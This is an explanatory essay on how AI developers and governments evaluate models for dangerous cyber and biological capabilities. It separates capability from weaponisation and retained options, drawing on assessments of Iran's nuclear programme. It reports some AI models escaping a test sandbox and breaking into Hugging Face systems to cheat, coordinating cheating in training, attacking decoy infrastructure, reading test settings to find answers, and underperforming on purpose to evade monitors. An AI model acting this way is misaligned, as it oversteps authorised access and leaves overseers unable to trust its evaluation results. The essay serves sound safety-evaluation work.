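# Tiers of dangerous-capability evaluation: separating what an AI model can do from what its developer intends

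## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the three levels

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and some governments run them too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding what precautions a model needs, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

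*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm, so an impressive skill isn't necessarily a dangerous one. An ordinary user with a model that explains uranium enrichment very well still lacks centrifuges and fissile material. The same model may matter a good deal more to a state that already owns the centrifuges.

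A dangerous-capability evaluation shows what a model can do. People who read the results often have other questions, such as whether anyone is turning the ability into a weapon or whether the developer is keeping that possibility in reserve. Some will take a high score as a sign of what the developer wants. One way to keep these questions separate is to sort the findings into three levels: technical capability, weaponisation-type work and retained option. This division follows a precedent in intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme. Applying it to AI is an analogy, and no AI company or government is known to have adopted it in full.

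### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows the usual order of work.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm with the AI model, to what, and by what route. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a decision-maker worries that software developers with no security training might attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and know the target from the inside, so help with programming or with scouting from outside would add little. They lack the ability to move from machine to machine within the network while running malicious code, so that is the capability to test. For Astra, OpenAI considered both a malicious person using the model to break into well-protected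 systems and the model itself taking actions that nobody authorised.

The evaluator then needs a task that stands in for the harm without causing it. Many cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others are much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a full takeover of this network involves 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a standard set of tasks in which the model writes programs, called exploits, that take advantage of publicly known software flaws. Experts also tested the model against a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack.

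An evaluation's result depends on the set-up as well as the task. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. Models on public sale refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal can be scored the same as a failure. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The handling of refusals can decide the outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on biological know-how, well under the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI used as its warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between, and OpenAI took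 the cautious reading. It still treats all such results as a lower bound, because better tools or longer runs could bring out more ability.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the benchmark uses public flaws, a perfect score may only mean that the model's training data included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set, and that it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In the expert-led tests, Astra escaped the sandbox that the browser uses to isolate web pages and ran commands on the underlying machine. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

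A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold, the cut-off at which a model moves into a higher tier with stricter rules. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that correspond closely to the threat model and that experts can apply without arguing afterwards about whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first model to do so. The expert-led tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system,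 so extending the results to "many" systems required judgement, which the company's framework allows.

The last stage is the response, which consists largely of safeguards. These are measures that limit harmful use of a model, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits or protection of its weights (the stored numbers needed to run a copy). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it added monitoring that can halt a task midway. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, some of them unrelated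 to security. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was describing safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxed research through internal use to public release.

The refusal figure and the ExploitBench score measure different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which assess whether a model needs safeguards, from red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to assess whether they are good enough.

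### The three levels

Technical capability is what a model can do when a skilled evaluator tries to get its best performance, regardless of anyone's intended use. Weaponisation-type work is any work that turns a general capability into something usable for a specified harm, whatever the work's stated purpose. A developer has a retained option when it maintains the ability to move quickly to harmful use but does not do so.

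Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in common office software. That is a technical capability, and it would remain one even if nobody ever ran the model again. Now suppose a team builds an attack tool that points the model at a chosen company's network, turns each flaw it finds into a working exploit and delivers the exploit. The team is doing weaponisation-type work, even if its members call the project a security audit. Another company has the same model but builds no such tool. It has a retained option, because it sells access only with refusals and filters in place but keeps a copy without them on its own servers, ready to run.

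A test of the model would show its skill at finding flaws, but not the attack tool or the unrestricted copy. To learn about those, an outsider has to find out what the team has built, what the company stores and who can run the copy. A developer needs some technical capability before it has anything to weaponise or hold in reserve. Beyond that, the levels have no fixed order, and a developer can keep an option open for years without doing any weaponisation-type work.

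Developers have ordinary reasons to keep unrestricted copies of their models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products from one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas and was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Developers also need such copies for good testing. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, one without the usual refusals, for several of its biological evaluations. The mere existence of an unrestricted copy therefore seems to be weak evidence about what a developer wants.

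### Three meanings of intent

Much of the confusion about dangerous capabilities comes from the word "intent", which writers apply to the developer, the user and the model itself.

Developer intent is what the people who control a model mean to do with it, while a user's aims are what a particular customer, or thief, wants from it. Shah and colleagues define two of their main categories of risk relative to the developer's intent. Misuse is a user deliberately instructing the AI system to cause harm against that intent, and misalignment is the system knowingly causing harm against it. Harm that the developer wanted would fit neither definition. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, so this is a gap rather than an error, but it means that the two definitions don't cover questions about a developer's own plans.

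With models, the better word is propensity: what a model tends to do unprompted, as distinct from what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in mathematics. In a standard model from psychological testing, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

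and a controls how sharply success rises around b. More ability never hurts. With a propensity such as risk aversion, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a curve that rises at a lower limit l by one that falls at an upper limit u:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. One of their illustrations is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% gamble is worth most on average, at $15, and both a reckless model and a timid one will miss it. An evaluator can therefore push a model towards its best performance on a capability, but there is no corresponding maximum of a propensity to push towards. The evaluator has to watch what the model does when left to choose.

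*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models such choices. Each model had a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. More relevant here, a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to choose the harmful tool.

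OpenAI placed decoy targets around some very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is a much stronger hacker. OpenAI adds that finding no failures in these tests does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

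Standard dangerous-capability evaluations measure none of these three things. They assume the user is hostile, and the evaluator plays that role. Developers increasingly run separate tests of propensity alongside them. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes how large developers test for dangerous capabilities but leaves model alignment out of scope. There is no test for developer intent. OpenAI plans for malicious users and a misaligned model, and it mentions malicious insiders, but it does not assess its own aims. Government testers do not assess developers' aims either. AISI's task in examining Anthropic's Mythos Preview was "not to judge Anthropic's motives", as the law firm Stephenson Harwood put it.

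### Why the separation matters

Mythos Preview took over the whole of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later. The two companies handled their models differently. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks but had a very different launch. There is no evidence here that either company meant harm. But if a military hacking unit had trained an equally capable model, it could also have scored 3 out of 10, and nobody could have told from the score which of the three developers was planning an attack.

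A developer's good intentions don't prevent harm either. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No one at OpenAI had asked them to do this. CSIS faults the company for carelessness, because weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating, and OpenAI patched the immediate flaw and resumed training. But an investigator who looked only for hostile intent would have found nothing wrong. Even a perfectly obedient model from a well-meaning developer can help a criminal who gets past its safeguards.

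Evaluators should investigate a developer's aims separately from a model's capabilities. An assessment that ignores those aims is incomplete, because risk depends on who holds the model. CSIS itself insists that evaluators specify the actor, since a state starts out much closer than a novice to being able to cause the same harm. But if evaluators included the developer's aims in the capability finding, a reassuring statement from a company could offset a high score, and two evaluators with identical test results could reach opposite findings because only one of them trusted the company.

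## The nuclear precedent for the three levels

In 2007 the American intelligence agencies had to report on Iran, which was acquiring a dangerous ability for reasons they could not establish. It was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, highly enriched uranium can go into a bomb, and the same centrifuges can produce either. Iran's government denied that it wanted a bomb.

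The agencies gave their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of written assessment. Most of it stayed secret, but the White House released the key judgments that December. The three levels follow the division in these judgments, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), where the agencies assessed separately whether Iran could build nuclear weapons, whether it was working on them and whether it was keeping the possibility open.

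### What the agencies judged

The agencies rated the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in that judgment, which depended on the information behind it. High confidence generally meant good information or a question that allowed a solid answer. Moderate confidence meant credible sources with too little corroboration, and low confidence meant fragmentary or doubtful sources. The agencies used both ratings when they judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran was very unlikely to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as early as late 2009.

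On capability, they had high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to. They had only moderate confidence about the date, and expected Iran to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013.

The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA, reprints the judgments with their supporting points, in which the agencies were less confident about broader claims. They had high confidence that the halt lasted at least several years, but only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Two of the bodies involved, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, had only moderate confidence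 that the halt covered the entire programme and not just the activities they knew about.

The agencies also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. They gave no confidence level for its present intent, writing that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons".

The last two judgments are compatible, because a government can decide to preserve an option without deciding whether to use it. But saying that Iran was "keeping open" an option already attributes some purpose to Iran. An assessor of AI developers could avoid attributing any purpose by asking only whether a short path to harmful use exists and whether the developer maintains it.

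A comparison with the previous estimate, from 2005, shows that judgments on one level can change while those on another stay much the same. In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but thought it unlikely to have one before the early to mid-2010s. Two years later they no longer claimed to know what Iran intended, yet their timetable for the uranium had barely changed. They also stated at the start of the 2007 estimate that they were not assuming Iran intended to build weapons. Squassoni (2007), in *Understanding the NIE*, contrasts this with the 2002 estimate on Iraq, in which analysts assumed hostile intentions and interpreted the capabilities to match.

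The judgment about the halt depended on a footnote, which defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponisation and secret work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006 and was expanding. So Iran could have no weapons programme in the Estimate's sense while still improving its ability to make bomb material. Squassoni points out that obtaining this material was the larger obstacle. Analysts generally assumed that a country could turn it into a weapon within six months of obtaining it.

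### What readers took from the Estimate

Hardly anyone outside the agencies noticed the footnote. According to Treverton, the opening clause, about the halt in 2003, drew attention away from everything after it, including the second half of the same sentence, which said that Iran was keeping its options open. President George W. Bush called the wording "eye-popping". Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, claimed a great victory. Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese, although the main target of American policy was civil enrichment, which the footnote had excluded.

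The order of the judgments had an innocent explanation. New rules told analysts to draw attention to any assessment that had changed, and the halt was the biggest change since 2005. The agency heads also believed they were approving a secret document for senior officials who already knew the subject. Bush decided only days later to release the judgments. By then nobody could easily rewrite them, because members of Congress had the secret version and could compare the two.

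Treverton considers the analysis itself sound. He was writing for the CIA, which had an interest in that verdict, but intelligence chiefs kept repeating the main findings until early 2012. He criticises the key judgments for not explaining that the supply of fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium fit for a bomb, would determine how fast Iran could move. He argues that the agencies should either have assessed the civil and military programmes together or opened with a prominent warning about what they had left out. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested a pie chart in which each slice represented one question and its size showed how much the answer mattered. The weaponisation slice would have been significant, but smaller than the enrichment slice.

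The same thing could easily happen with an AI developer. Suppose an assessor reports that a company has stopped building attack tools, and adds in a footnote that the company's newest model is much better at breaking into networks. Many readers would conclude that the danger had passed. If the assessor published only the model's score, other readers might conclude that the company was preparing an attack. The assessor should therefore present the findings on all three levels together and define terms such as "attack tool" in the main text. If a level has no finding, the assessor should say so in the summary, because readers tend to fill the gap themselves. Squassoni saw many observers do this in 2007, when they inferred from the halted programme that Iran no longer wanted weapons.

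### How inspectors judged weapons-related work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, spent years examining the work that the 2007 Estimate described as halted, and published its conclusions in the *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). The inspectors concentrated on an implosion device, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts, and divided the relevant work into twelve areas.

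Three of these concerned organisation and supply: how Iran managed the work, what it tried to buy and where it might have obtained nuclear material. Six concerned the device: its nuclear components, its detonators, the system for setting off the explosives evenly, experiments with a substitute core, computer modelling, and the neutron source that starts the reaction. The remaining three were preparations for a test, fitting the device into a missile, and the mechanism that would arm and fire it.

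Most of the difficulty came from equipment with more than one use. Iran had developed detonators that could fire within a millionth of a second of each other, as an implosion device requires. It told the inspectors that it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents with explosives, and it listed five. The inspectors found that the accidents did not fit the detonator project's dates and were unrelated to it. Iran also mentioned a use in oil and gas wells, and the inspectors accepted that this was consistent with practice in that industry. They concluded that the detonators had features relevant to a nuclear device, but acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing.

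At Parchin, a military complex, the inspectors were looking for a large steel chamber in which Iran could have tested explosives on a substitute core. Iran said the building in question had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The inspectors' samples contained no trace of such chemicals, and satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had been there in 2000. But by the time the inspectors got inside, in September 2015, the cylinder was gone and Iran had spent more than three years rebuilding and landscaping the site. The IAEA said this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

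After reviewing each area, the inspectors considered how well the information fitted together over time. They concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards without being part of a coordinated effort, including computer modelling between 2005 and 2009. None of the work had advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of any such work after 2009.

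These conclusions concern what people did, how far they got and whether someone was coordinating them. The inspectors did not need to decide what Iran's leaders ultimately wanted, and they did not need a confession. Iran denied throughout that a coordinated programme had existed. Coordination mattered because it helped show what individual items were for. A fast detonator has several possible uses, but far fewer when the same organisation is also studying how to fit a new round payload into a missile.

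The IAEA returned to the subject a decade later, after its board asked for a full account of possible undeclared nuclear material. The agency delivered that account in May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June, the IAEA (2025) told the board that three undeclared locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had also tried to clean up the locations. However, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* quotes the inspectors' finding of "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme, and adds that the past violations do not show whether Iran intends to develop weapons in future.

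According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the inspectors now believed that Iran had tested four full-scale hemispherical implosion systems in 2003 and had planned a "cold test", a trial of a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. That seems a good deal more than a feasibility study, and it makes the 2015 assessment look mild. The inspectors also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from the old programme at a warehouse site from 2009 to 2018. Such storage belongs under retained option, because it can shorten the path back to a weapon even if nobody is working on one.

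Albright and colleagues, who wanted the case sent to the UN Security Council, objected to the report's use of the word "structured" because they believe that weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form. Iran argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that its programme was peaceful. That conclusion goes too far, because the absence of diversion is a finding about material, and a government could leave its declared uranium untouched for years while keeping open the option of using it.

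### Latency and hedging

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, defines nuclear latency as a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor has a little latency, and one with large enrichment plants, suitable missiles and experts in the right explosives has a lot. Latency does not include intent. Squassoni gives Japan as an example of a country with all the ingredients for a bomb and no intention of building one. Libya intended to build a bomb but lacked the means until the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied help.

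A hedging country deliberately develops or maintains the ability to build a weapon but stops short of building one. Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, whom Brewer quotes, call this "latency with intent". The country intends to have the option of building a weapon, but it need not plan to do so.

The political scientist Vipin Narang has a narrower category, the "hard hedger", for the most advanced cases. In Brewer's summary, a hard hedger can produce weapons-grade material, has done theoretical work on nuclear weapons, has worked on ways to deliver them, and has a mainstream political debate about whether to seek the bomb. Brewer finds that Iran met all these criteria between 2023 and 2025. The list is useful as a model because outsiders can look for evidence of each criterion without knowing what the leadership has secretly decided. But it doesn't match the third level exactly, because it includes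 theoretical and delivery work, which is weaponisation-type work that a retained option does not require.

### What the option brought Iran

A country that hedges hopes to get some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without the dangers of building one. Brewer examined whether Iran got that protection during the regional conflict that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. By then, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

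For about six months the option seemed to be working. Groups allied with Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the Americans first struck back. The United States also held off from formally censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and again in March 2024, because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. Iranian officials boasted about their ability to build a bomb. Asked whether Iran could do it, a former head of its nuclear organisation compared the task to building a car, and said that Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox. In April 2024, after Iran and Israel had begun to attack each other directly, Iranian officials threatened to build nuclear weapons if Israel crossed certain lines.

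Israel crossed most of them. Over the following months it also destroyed much of the military strength of Iran's allies and damaged Iran's air defences and missile production. The public threats became rarer, which Brewer takes as a sign that Iran's leaders now expected such threats to provoke an attack. Meanwhile Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling, metallurgy and work with explosives that could help build a bomb. American officials said this was neither a revived weapons programme nor evidence of a decision to build a bomb. By July 2024, however, American intelligence agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, partly because of this work, and the United States joined in. American and Israeli intelligence agencies both assessed that Iran's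 supreme leader had not yet approved a bomb.

Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. This is one case, and he notes other factors. Iran's conventional forces had become weak, and the new American president was willing to let Israel attack, whereas the previous one had urged restraint. American restraint in the early months also had other motives, chiefly the wish to avoid a wider war.

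The Iranian case raises a serious objection to keeping the levels apart. Brewer observes that once a country is close enough to a bomb, whether it has begun to build one can seem to decision-makers "like a distinction without a difference". If they will act on the capability anyway, the other levels may not seem worth assessing. But the levels call for different remedies. A government can negotiate a limit on enrichment, but that limit would not stop computer modelling of a warhead. Decision-makers can also act on a capability without claiming to have established intent. OpenAI's thresholds already trigger safeguards without any finding on intent.

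### Where the analogy breaks down

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%. Analysts can use such figures to work out how long Iran would take to make enough material for a weapon. This is called "breakout time", and its counterpart for AI is time to use. AI evaluators have no comparable unit for measuring capability, as the two readings of GPT-6 Astra's biology test showed.

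The percentages can also be evidence of purpose. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment, and Albright and colleagues say that the highly enriched uranium from its underground plant at Fordow had no civilian use. A high score on a hacking test doesn't indicate purpose in this way, because a defender looking for flaws to repair needs the same skill as an attacker. Technical capability is therefore even weaker evidence of intent for AI than for nuclear technology.

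A bomb also requires separate work after the material is ready, and much of that work has few other uses. With AI, the gap between capability and weapon can be much smaller. Astra found the flaws and also wrote working exploits, so it did part of the weaponisation during an ordinary evaluation. Biological weapons are closer to the nuclear case because someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so the boundary between the first two levels is likely to be clearer in biology than in cybersecurity.

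Another problem is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because material taken from one place is then missing from it. In 2011 the IAEA noticed a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of one Iranian laboratory. It later judged the amount to be within measurement error, but in 2025 it was still trying to establish what had become of uranium metal made there. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An inspector who finds one unrestricted copy can't infer how many others exist.

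AI also differs from the nuclear case in who holds the capability. Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a legal basis for asking questions and visiting sites. The most capable AI models belong mainly to private companies, which are not parties to that treaty, and verifying an agreement about AI would be a separate problem. These companies also sell access to their models, so their customers' intentions matter too, whereas analysts of Iran's nuclear programme could concentrate on the intentions of one government.

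However, a legal right to inspect is of limited use without cooperation. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors had still never seen another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the year before. Uranium is easier to measure than AI capability, but inspectors need access to measure it.

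### What carries over

The most useful part of the precedent is the form of the 2007 judgments, which does not depend on any property of uranium. An assessor of an AI developer can also reach a separate finding on each level, state a confidence level for each, and say "we do not know" about the developer's intent without withdrawing the other findings. Separate confidence levels may matter more for AI because the quality of the evidence varies so much. Evaluators can test a model directly, but they may have only the company's account of what its staff have built.

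The method of the 2015 assessment also applies to AI, though less well. Whether a project involves a detonator or a tool that directs a model at a particular network, investigators can ask who is coordinating it, what it has bought or built, and whether the civilian explanation fits the dates and technical details. They will probably find fewer physical traces of a software project, because it doesn't need an explosives chamber that satellites could photograph.

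The pace of nuclear assessments is harder to apply to AI. Critics of the 2007 Estimate asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart, given that they had taken four years to notice that Iran had halted its programme. The IAEA's assessment came twelve years after the coordinated work had ended, and important details emerged ten years after that. AI developers replace their leading models within months. An investigation at the nuclear pace would describe a model that the developer had long since retired, so findings about weaponisation-type work and retained options would need to be dated and frequently renewed.

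## Technical capability

Technical capability is the easiest of the three levels to test because an evaluator can run a model and see what it does. It is defined as the model's performance under strong elicitation, for a specified actor with specified resources, with respect to a specified harm. The same score can support different findings if the elicitation, actor, resources, or harm changes.

Gekker and colleagues suggest one possible threshold for programmers who might attack the infrastructure where they work: the model can write malicious code that spreads between machines inside the network, with a high probability of evading standard security software. This threshold specifies an actor, a starting position and an obstacle, so experts could test it and argue about the result. A report saying only that the model was "dangerous at hacking" would be too vague to disprove.

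The definition also excludes what a model does without being asked. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers explicitly directed it to and gave it network access. Leaving out those conditions would turn a finding about capability into a claim about propensity.

### Ladders and gates

CSIS uses an image of ladders and gates to explain why the actor matters so much. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff or legal authority. Almost every actor already has some of these. An AI model can add rungs to the ladder, and the danger depends on whether they are the ones the actor lacks.

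In a recent example described by CSIS, researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The researchers were experts with specially adapted models, synthetic DNA and a laboratory for the screening. A novice with the same models could generate sequences but would have no means of making viruses from them, while a malicious group with a well-equipped laboratory might lack only the designs.

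It is easy to misjudge which capability people lack. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is a large effect, but it does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. But in a separate trial, in which 153 people did the laboratory work, access to AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. These people apparently lacked more than written instructions. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about current ones, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

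Companies' assessments differ in how many tiers they cover. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of many consecutive steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. Bottleneck assessments are cheaper than simulations, but they depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck.

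A model can make actors more dangerous even when they already have the skills to cause harm. A criminal gang that can break into one company may use a model to break into a hundred without learning to do anything new. Gekker and colleagues therefore count the ability to work at a much larger scale as a critical capability in its own right.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating is able to do it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time or struggled with badly designed tools. The best performance anyone has observed is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

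*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a standard test missing something a model can do. On ExploitBench, each model had 300 turns to write an exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine on which OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra. Mythos Preview achieved the top result, arbitrary code execution, on 21 of the flaws. No other model achieved it on the standard set-up, but one did so on two flaws when it ran in a proprietary scaffold.

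An easy test also hides ability, because a perfect score shows only that the model's limit is above the hardest question. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic launched it.

However, the lower bound holds only if the successes are real. On one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw and its fix. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then gained access by exploiting a different one it recalled from memory. In a biology test, some unfinished versions of Astra used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many of the answers were correct. OpenAI has since retired that test, partly for this reason.

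Preventing such shortcuts can make a test less realistic. Gekker and colleagues describe this problem in tests of whether a model can find software flaws. Even if a flaw wasn't in the training data, the model may find a description of it online. The evaluator can cut off internet access, but real attackers have it. OpenAI now keeps ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, offline throughout each run to limit cheating and make it harder for the model to escape the test environment. This seems sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, but the results may understate what a model with internet access could do.

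### How evaluators try to close the gap

The simplest method is better prompting. A model may answer a question in one wording and not in another, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing several. An expert can do more by suggesting where to look and stopping the model from wasting days on a dead end. But the test then measures the model and the expert together, which is appropriate if the worry is a skilled attacker with an AI assistant, but not if it is a model working alone.

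Results also depend on the tools and time a model is given, and on what counts as a success. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had two hours for each of 898 tasks, with certain security defences switched off. Cheng and colleagues report that it broke in through the intended flaw on 157 tasks, or 226 when break-ins through other flaws are included. The lower number is the better measure of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but the higher one is probably closer to the danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. Neither number measures how the model would do with all the defences switched on.

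Evaluators also remove refusals or correct for them. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge on Astra, and the model scored above the warning line on three after correction for refusals. It was above the line on two of these even when refusals counted as failures, but on the 60-question test described earlier it was above the line only after the correction. On the fourth test, which involved finding errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct, against a line of 54%.

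The helpful-only version of a model, which is trained not to refuse requests, sometimes scores lower than the ordinary version. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. These differences may be noise, or the training that removes refusals may slightly reduce the model's capability. Either way, it makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score.

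None of these methods guarantees an honest best effort, because a model or its developer may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

The most thorough form of elicitation is to train the model further on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Testing the models as released would have been of little use, because users can train away the refusals and OpenAI can't recall the copies.

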